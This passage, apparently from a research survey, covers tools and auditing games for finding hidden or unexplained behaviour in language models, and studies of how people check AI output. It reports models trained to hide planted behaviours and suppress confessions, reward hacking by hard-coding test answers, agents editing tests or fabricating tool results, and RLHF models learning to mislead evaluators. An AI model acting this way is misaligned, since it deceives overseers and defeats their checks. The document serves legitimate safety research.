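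In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA text referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA text, the predictor had found that the name appeared only in that setting.

NLA text usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated a causal link between them for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Looser hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by only 0.001.

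Predictors seem to have taken the missing connection as a sign that an edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Šekrst and Geld feared that regulators would make this mistake, and Opus, a capable language model, made it even with the full transcript.

The result is strong evidence about these tools when used this way, but the test was narrow. Predictors could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This excludes one of the better uses of NLAs, suggesting an intervention, as in the "rabbit" and "mouse" experiment. The best possible score is also unknown, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict.

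The result may also depend on which tools and behaviours the test covered. NLAs for small open models have been much less truthful than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, so a better NLA might have helped. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt among many other things.

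### Whether NLA text reports an influence

Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* looked for the same missing connection in a simpler setting. Sood asked two open models, one Qwen and one Gemma, each question with and without pressure towards one answer. In the main tests, the questions came from opinion surveys, and the pressure was a persona with a stated preference, a claim that most people chose a certain option, or a run of examples with the same answer. A model counted as swayed if the pressure changed its answer to the one suggested.

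An NLA then described the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words in this description. The classifier identified the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of at least 0.81 where there was enough data to measure it. It predicted whether the pressure had changed the answer with an AUROC of 0.58–0.60, no better than a classifier given only the answer.

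The activations contained more information than the NLA text conveyed. When the pressure was a claim about what most people chose, a linear probe reached 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the NLA text. For the persona, the gap was much smaller (0.68 compared with 0.60). Denamganaï had found a similar gap in a separate experiment with hints. The comparison shows what the NLA left out, but not which tool makes the better monitor, because a probe is trained on exactly the question at hand.

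Sood suspected that NLA training never rewards the missing statement. To test this, Sood added to each of 200 texts a sentence saying that the user's opinion had or hadn't influenced the model. The true version helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, and both did worse than an irrelevant sentence. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because if the verbalizer hardly ever wrote such sentences during training, the reconstructor had no chance to learn how to use them.

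Sood's check on language model judges gives a reason for caution when counting what a tool leaves out. Sood planted the same unusual word in every text from a swayed run and in none of the others, then asked a judge to pick the swayed run from each pair. The judge was right 43% of the time for one model and 70.5% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 0.6% figure for explicit causes also came from a judge. Karvonen and colleagues hand-checked the texts their judge flagged, which would catch false alarms but not misses. The figure is probably still about right, because they were counting statements that named the influence outright, and Sood's judge did well on those.

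### Training models to predict or explain themselves

Developers can use counterfactual experiments to train models as well as test them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model's reasoning if a second model can use it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Under this reward, a model can still follow a professor's opinion as long as it says so in its reasoning.

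The training raised a monitor's score by about 35 points with planted cues, but by only 2 points with a broader range of changed questions. It also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. Models may therefore learn to report one kind of influence without getting much better at explaining their behaviour in general.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on two forms of data from CHIVE. In the yes/no form, the model receives its own transcript and predicts whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Training on this form generalised well to new investigations, conversations generated by an automated testing tool, and planted cues, which were absent from the training data. On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8.

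In the other form, the models explained in words why they had behaved as they did. The larger model became better at recognising when a planted cue had affected its answer, but the smaller one didn't. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because the models had learned to propose specific, confident edits that were often wrong. Reliable explanations would be more useful than yes/no answers, since they could reveal a cause the reader hadn't considered. But during training, the models seem to have learned the style of a good investigation faster than they learned to reach the right conclusions.

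#### Whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself

A model might have information about itself that no outside observer can learn from its behaviour. The usual test is to train another model on the same data about the first and compare how well the two predict the first one's behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) applies this test to questions that experiments on the model can answer, such as how its output would change if someone replaced part of an activation or removed a hint from the prompt. On the hint questions, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour exactly in 83% of cases after training, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9% for Qwen3-8B before training.

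Karvonen and colleagues used the same two models with CHIVE's more varied claims and found no such advantage. They aren't sure why, but with such varied data, both models may still have been learning how the first one generally behaves.

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so its explanations may describe how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested this by varying the share of training labels that matched the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% matched, Qwen3-8B's explanations followed its new behaviour rather than its old one. At 60% or below, they matched neither. A developer can therefore tolerate some outdated labels but would need to check how many there are.

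#### A separate role for reporting

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a third role, the "observer", to the usual user and assistant. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant but answers questions about it in the third person, and its training rewards only accuracy. In the first stage, it learns to predict the assistant's responses and to recognise traits, such as a persona, that a hidden instruction has given the assistant. In the second stage, it reasons about harder questions, including counterfactual ones produced by CHIVE's method, and receives a Brier score for its stated probabilities.

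The observer in Qwen3.6-27B had an average AUROC of 0.907 on tests for behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking. A stronger outside model reading the transcript scored 0.828, an activation oracle 0.796, and asking the assistant follow-up questions 0.776. These are good results, although the reward hacking test had only 40 cases.

Counterfactual training probably contributed little to the best score, because the first stage alone reached 0.904. It mattered more when the observer reasoned before writing down a probability. In that case, the second stage raised the average from 0.719 to 0.823, which is still lower than the score taken directly from the probabilities of the answer words. Torrielli and colleagues found a similar result with activation oracles.

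Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as evidence that sharing weights with the assistant helps. The gap may exaggerate the benefit, because an outside model without that training scored much higher than both, at 0.828. Something other than a lack of access may therefore have lowered their scores.

All of these tests asked yes/no questions, so nobody yet knows how accurately the observer answers open-ended ones. The paper recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Li and colleagues advise checking a model's reports about itself with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

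### Untested causes and behaviours that can't be rerun

A counterfactual experiment can reveal a cause that the model's own reasoning leaves out, but only if someone thinks to test it. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list and write a story about them, it included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a hit. CHIVE found that the show's place at the top of the list mattered more. Moving it to the end cut its selection to 4 of 30 responses. If Opus hadn't suggested this change, the show's popularity would have remained a reasonable explanation.

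Supporters of free-text tools often argue that the tools are most useful here, because they can suggest causes an investigator would have missed. Karvonen and colleagues checked the four main examples from the original NLA paper, including the planned rhyme. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In at least 60% of attempts for each example, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the model's first three guesses. Four published cases are a small sample, and a behaviour is easier to describe well once its cause is known. But the result suggests that, for a single known behaviour, choosing between plausible causes is often harder than thinking of them.

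Testing one edit at a time can also miss a cause when another cause would produce the same behaviour. Suppose either a strict deadline or the line "all tests must pass" is enough to make the invoicing agent edit the test. Removing one of them doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so CHIVE would label both claims false, although the agent would behave well if both were removed. An investigator can test pairs of edits, but 15 possible causes make 105 pairs.

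Rare behaviours take far more runs to test. If an agent sabotages its work once in 1,000 attempts, 30 attempts with an edited prompt will show no sabotage 97% of the time, even if the edit has no effect. An investigator would need about 3,000 attempts without sabotage after an edit to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000. CHIVE avoids this problem by ignoring behaviours that occur less than 30% of the time, but that excludes much of what worries auditors.

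Some behaviours can't safely be repeated. A developer can rerun an agent on a copy of the invoicing program, but can't let an agent delete a customer's database 30 times to find out why it did so. The developer can instead replay the transcript and stop the agent before its command runs, or build a simulation, though an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, change the prompt and measure how the probability of each word in the model's original response changes, so the model doesn't have to respond again. They applied this method to moral dilemmas in which the user suggested that the dilemma's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of two small models by 4 and 10 points, but a search of 500 responses from each found that one model acknowledged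 the suggestion in only 4 and the other in 113.

Comparing the probabilities showed where the suggestion affected a response, including changes in wording that a reader would have no reason to notice. If an agent has already done something irreversible, an investigator could make the same comparison from the saved transcript without running any commands. They would still need access to the model's probabilities and an idea of which part of the prompt to change.

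## Auditing games and whether investigators can use what a tool says

Counterfactual experiments start from a behaviour that someone has already noticed, but auditors often don't know what they are looking for. Auditing games test tools under that condition. Researchers train an unusual behaviour into a model, then give an investigator the model and a tool and see whether the investigator can identify the behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they can check the answer. They can also run the game without the tool to measure how much it helped.

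### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary replies. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, show up only in certain situations.

Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of hiding it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations in which an assistant shows it. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model that behaves this way. All 56 models play the part of PRISM-4. Many models confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the 56 on replies with the confessions edited out. They trained the other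 half on such replies too, but also to avoid their original confessions, which hid the behaviour better.

The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Human teams have also played such games, and three of four found the hidden objective in one 2025 game, but people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Haiku can always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses. The run succeeds if a language-model classifier classifies any of them as describing the planted behaviour. Each set-up's score comes from 896 runs, with 16 per model. The grading is generous because a run can succeed with nine wrong guesses, whereas an auditor of a real model would still have to work out which guess was right.

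Three of the tools make the model write something other than a normal reply. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the reply and the model continues. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message. In text completion, it continues plain text with no chat format. Each tool also has an assisted version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the investigator receives all the prompts and their results.

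| Extra tool | What the investigator receives | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replies to its own prompts | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The model's text, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 20 or 100 prompts with their results | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | The same | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | The same | 58.0% |
| Petri | Summaries of 50 conversations, with transcripts on request | 30.9% |
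| Honesty steering | A normal reply and a steered one | 22.3% |

Petri is an open-source auditing agent that holds test conversations with a model, and a judge model then summarises the conversations. Honesty steering adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make the model more truthful.

Honesty steering is one of five interpretability tools in the game. The others are a second kind of steering, based on prefills that draw out confessions, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows the words that an activation partway through the model points towards. How much these tools helped depended on the model:

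| Behaviour planted with | Training to hide it | Average change with the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each comparison relies on only 224 runs without a tool, so the two declines could be due to chance. The tools averaged in the first row also varied widely. Honesty steering scored 11 points below the investigator with no extra tool on the models in that row, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. SAEs and the logit lens added little on any type of model, so most of the gain came from activation oracles and prefill-based steering.

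### The tool-to-agent gap

Running the full game takes a lot of resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool's output separately. They gave the output to a language model and asked for ten guesses at the answer. A judge that knew the answer also decided whether single outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

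Investigators underuse tools. In two-thirds of runs with unassisted text completion, they never tried it. On behaviours that the assisted version reliably revealed, they succeeded only about 15% of the time. When prefilling, they often started the model's reply with words it would probably have written anyway.

Investigators also struggle to tell which of a tool's outputs are useful. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. Half of the runs with Petri tested ideas taken from it, such as self-preservation, which investigators without Petri almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, and its developers didn't design them to cover every kind of worrying behaviour. With Petri, investigators found that the model deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without it, but found its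 concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, so investigators spent their time on false leads.

An investigator with good evidence may still not think of the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers, and its active SAE features included one for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The connection is obvious to someone who knows the answer, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hard-coding. Investigators can also misinterpret evidence given as text. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

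#### Filtering the output

Unfiltered output from the interpretability tools would have made the noise much worse. For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 prompts and took the 50 most active features at every token. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded features that concerned only syntax or other low-level patterns, then rated from 0 to 1 how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme. The tool dropped tokens that scored below 0.4. The activation oracle answered the same question five times at each token, and its answers also needed several stages of filtering.

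The investigator saw what another language model had selected from the output. Some selection is probably unavoidable, but a filter that looks for a common theme could discard the one odd feature an auditor needed to see.

The paper chose the SAE threshold by checking which setting best revealed the known behaviour in 12 of the 56 models. Nobody could do this with a real model whose faults are unknown. The paper's main example of SAEs helping comes from one of those 12 models, whose known behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 with SAEs, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and text completion.

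### Form and content

The best three tools all return concrete examples of what the model wrote rather than summaries or labels, but this doesn't alone explain their success. Honesty steering also returns concrete replies, and it came last. The unassisted tools return the same kind of text as the assisted ones and didn't help at all. The assisted versions added a large and varied set of prompts that the investigator didn't have to write. Petri's summaries differ from these examples in subject as well as form, so its low score is weak evidence about summaries in general.

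An investigator can follow up concrete examples directly. When the model that favours Anthropic researchers had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as staff of different AI companies and saw the favouritism. With assisted user sampling, the investigator found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models that were weaker at hiding it, while none of the interpretability tools helped.

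Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separate form from content better. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that uses one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies learned to give the true reason for their decisions, some learned to give a false reason about unrelated facts, and some learned only to answer. An investigator saw ten decisions, with or without a tool's output for the same ten, and had to predict others. These are the shares of correct predictions:

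| Investigator has | Model trained to give no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| And the model's written reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| And relevance scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| And logit lens output | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| And SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Written reasons were the most useful output when true and the least useful when false, although they had the same form either way. The relevance scores, which estimate how much each fact affected the decision, helped in all three cases.

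The logit lens also produces numbers, but they barely track whether a fact is in the hidden rule. Zhong and colleagues scored each fact with each tool and asked what explained the differences. Whether the fact was in the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance scores, but only 2% in logit lens scores. Another 47% of the variation in logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. Because the logit lens score for "horsepower" mostly reflects the word itself, it won't help anyone learn whether horsepower is in the rule.

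*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report its own learned behaviours in free text. With the same kind of investigator, it outperformed every other tool on AuditBench, including those with access to activations. The adapter was trained on models with other planted behaviours, so this is good evidence that a model can report behaviours the adapter wasn't trained on. Together with the poor results for Petri's prose, it suggests that what a tool measures, and how well, matters more than whether it reports in words or numbers.

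### The NLA auditing game

In AuditBench, the investigator has to say what a model does, while in a game used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it also has to say why. The model in this game is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 mistaken preferences, such as liking recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wins by discovering that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models.

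Anthropic reports that the investigator won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA text for the reply, which described the habit as a known bias of reward models. SAEs revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the habits.

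This is an advantage, but the investigator still failed in more than five runs out of six. Repeating the audit would help, because if each run had an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one correct report about 75% of the time. Someone would then have to recognise a correct report among up to nine wrong ones.

NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks investigators found. They mainly helped investigators connect a quirk they had already seen with its cause. This looks more encouraging than Karvonen and colleagues' finding that NLAs didn't help predict the causes of naturally occurring behaviour, but here the cause was a single idea that the model's training data described by name.

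Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the investigator could search. When it could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, so the NLA added nothing. When it also had data from the later stages, it mostly searched that data because it expected the fault to come from there. It did worse as a result, and in this case the NLA helped.

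Some details of the set-up favoured the NLA. It read a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific habits but never reward models, and an auditor would not normally know which layer to choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the old rule had undervalued reports based on such evidence, but it probably benefited the NLA most.

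The NLA also started as a copy of the model under study, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the Oxford documents. Some of its text may have come from those weights instead of from the activation, which is the problem Li and colleagues found with earlier tools. The source doesn't matter if an investigator only needs a lead, but it does matter if they claim that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

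What an NLA reveals also depends on how long it is trained and how people use it. Mentions of reward models rose sharply about halfway through this NLA's training, and nobody could explain why. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs improved on every test during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the NLAs got better at revealing secret words but worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

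They also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. NLA text sometimes revealed this with phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging the activations over a longer stretch of tokens made such hints more common, up to about the length of the invented passage, and would also let investigators cover a long transcript with less computation. But averaging also hid secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of a reply. An investigator who doesn't know what the fault is therefore can't know how many tokens to average over.

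### Results depend on how researchers make the test models

Both games use models trained on documents that describe their hidden behaviour, which probably makes some tools look better than they are. Based on AuditBench's published figures, assisted text completion succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents and about 31% on those trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will readily write more of them, so the tool may be recovering training text instead of detecting behaviour. When a developer accidentally rewards the wrong behaviour, there are no such documents to recover.

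AuditBench's overall ranking averages results across equal numbers of four kinds of model, and nobody knows which kind is most like a real misaligned model. On the hardest kind, trained on conversations and more strongly trained to hide their behavior, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and none improved the success rate by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark made only of these models would have shown almost no difference between the tools.

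AuditBench's models also differ in how strongly they show their behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that difference in *The Model Organism Lottery*. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted fault.) They trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food, using seven training methods. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the behaviour appeared about equally often under every method. Interpretability tools still did far better on some versions than on others, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

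They then trained 96 more models to imitate the replies of models that already had a quirk. An activation oracle revealed the quirk in these imitators 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training uses unnatural text, which leaves traces that the tools detect. The imitators learned from more ordinary replies. Quirks were also hard to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, instead of adding them afterwards.

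Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are unlikely to be due to chance. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines how planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model, which can affect what the tools find. Across 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

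The damage can also distort comparisons between interpretability tools and asking the model directly. Some of the Pando models were trained only on one-word answers and gave no reason when asked for one. A less damaged model with the same hidden rule might have explained its answers, leaving less for an interpretability tool to add.

Correcting for the damage isn't straightforward. Wang and colleagues audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. A tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. All three interpretability tools helped investigators find the racial bias, but steering made investigators worse at finding an age bias.

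To compare two tools fairly, a researcher therefore needs to test both on the same models, made in several ways, and report the results for each kind of model separately. Even then, the models may have faults that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in a fifth of AuditBench's original transcripts, the model continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. They traced this to a mistake in the training data for the stronger hiding method, corrected it, and reran the experiments. The retrained models they checked still sometimes went off topic or made up facts about themselves. An investigator who reported only these faults would fail the game, although the developer of a real model would want to know about them.

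## Studies of people checking AI output

Language models did most of the investigating in those games, but people also review flagged transcripts and approve agents' work. A written reason could help them catch errors, or it could just make them more confident in what the AI told them. Researchers usually test this by giving people advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong and varying what comes with the advice.

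### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Its clearest example is a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a way out, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in a few seconds. A valid route is a certificate that the maze has a way out, just as the factors of 1,000,001 are a certificate that it isn't prime. If the route crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way out. Fok and Weld also think it hardly matters whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

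Most explanations in this research show which words or facts most influenced the AI. Learning that a prediction of reoffending depended mainly on the defendant's age doesn't help anyone tell whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification, and by whether people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In all five results with verifiable explanations, they did. In 21 of the other 24, they did not, and in the remaining three, people also outperformed both when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The split may look cleaner than it is, because Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted them, and some of their decisions look close. For example, they counted written arguments about a long text as unverifiable in one experiment and verifiable in another, where the arguments were interactive.

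*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the source of two of the 24 results. About 100 crowdworkers in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the words behind the answer were also highlighted. In all three tasks, people who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, even when a researcher chose the explanations by hand. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong.

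In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied the effort needed to check an AI's suggestions in five experiments with 731 crowdworkers. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

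| Change | Maze size | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting the AI's route, compared with giving only its answer | 10 × 10 | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| | 25 × 25 | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| | 50 × 50 | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.8) |
| Highlighting the route, compared with describing it in words | 25 × 25 | 1.6 (0.6 to 2.8) |
| | 50 × 50 | 1.6 (0.7 to 2.6) |
| Paying 50 cents for each right answer instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.5) |

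(The reductions are estimates from a statistical model, so they are not percentages.)

The highlighted route clearly helped only in the largest mazes, where checking it saved the most work. The written route ("left, up, right") contained the same information but was no better than no explanation. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

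These results are encouraging for explanations that are easy to check, but checking was unusually conclusive in the mazes because whenever the AI was wrong, its route visibly crossed a wall. By contrast, a false sentence in a monitor's rationale usually looks just like a true one.

### Explanations compared with evidence

Fact-checking with an AI's explanation is closer to reviewing a monitor's report, because the explanation is prose and may be false. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowdworkers 20 difficult claims each to judge, half of them true. The crowdworkers were in five groups of 16, and each group got a different kind of help. ChatGPT's explanations, which included a verdict, were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when ChatGPT's explanation was right and when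 it was wrong.

| Help | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with passages, and 59% with no help. When accuracy is this close, explanations have the advantage because they took less than half as long as passages. But given the accuracies in the table, people are right more often with explanations than with passages only if the explanations themselves are right more than about 70% of the time.

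People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more care. When they did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. Adding the explanation to the passages gave no significant benefit over the passages alone, and on claims where the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 11 points lower. (With only 16 people in each group, some of that gap could be chance.)

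Participants who saw only an explanation were less confident than those who saw passages, both when their judgments were right and when they were wrong, but they still mostly agreed with the explanation.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated the parts of an explanation more finely. Google DeepMind had built an AI that fact-checks sentences from Gemini's replies by searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about it and giving a verdict. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which this AI was least confident. The AI was correct on 60.5% of them, while people without help were correct 69.3% of the time. Nine other groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's output.

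Accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. These people were right 73.3% of the time. They did better than unaided people where the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% where the AI was right but lowered it below the unaided level where the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

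With nine kinds of help to compare, there was perhaps a one in ten chance that one of them would look this good by luck. The result is more believable because Si and colleagues found something similar with a different AI and different claims. But by a later round, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped on the difficult ones. People now did significantly worse with the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, than with no help.

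Explanations can also discourage people from looking at evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to decide, for each of eight claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents with a click. Of the people who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the evidence. This fell to 57% among those given a written explanation of the verdict, and to 55% among those given an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

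Yet the three groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates (36%, 39% and 32%), with no significant differences. Perhaps people opened the documents only when an explanation looked doubtful, as some of their comments suggest. They could also ask for more research without having to decide that the AI was wrong.

People seem to check evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies people clicked on links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. In their own study, where the documents opened beside the claim, 64% of participants opened both documents every time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers, but warns that irrelevant sources or broken links presumably wouldn't. If a monitor cites "line 212" of a log, people will probably check it more often if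 the line appears next to the claim.

### Training models to help people check

To make the prose itself more useful, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained language models to write critiques of code. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a model's output guide its training. In an example from OpenAI, a program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", and it tested whether each file's path began with those characters. The model's critique was that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. This critique is useful because a programmer can test it by creating a folder called "/safedir2".

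On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' reviews to human ones 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as a critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the people evidently discarded some of the critics' false claims.

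That is better evidence for written reasons than most experiments on explanations offer. Fok and Weld's argument may explain why, since programmers can often test a claim about a bug. The preference figures are weaker evidence because someone comparing two reviews may not notice that one of the bugs is imaginary, just as reward models could choose the right response for the wrong reasons.

Training on people's approval can also make errors harder for people to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared how accurately people evaluated a model's answers before and after ordinary RLHF. On programming tasks, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Training had rewarded answers that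 satisfied the evaluators' usual checks, though nobody had set out to train a misleading model.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train for checkable answers instead. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
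3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The sneaky solutions give the verifier harder examples to learn from in the next round. People with limited time then checked solutions from different stages of training. As training progressed, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the problems were elementary school maths, and that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to be correct.

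A small model can stand in for a human reader during training, at least for simple maths. But the game that made correct solutions easier to check also produced a sneaky prover, whose wrong solutions fooled people more often. A reader who doesn't know which prover wrote a solution therefore can't take its clarity as a sign that it is correct.

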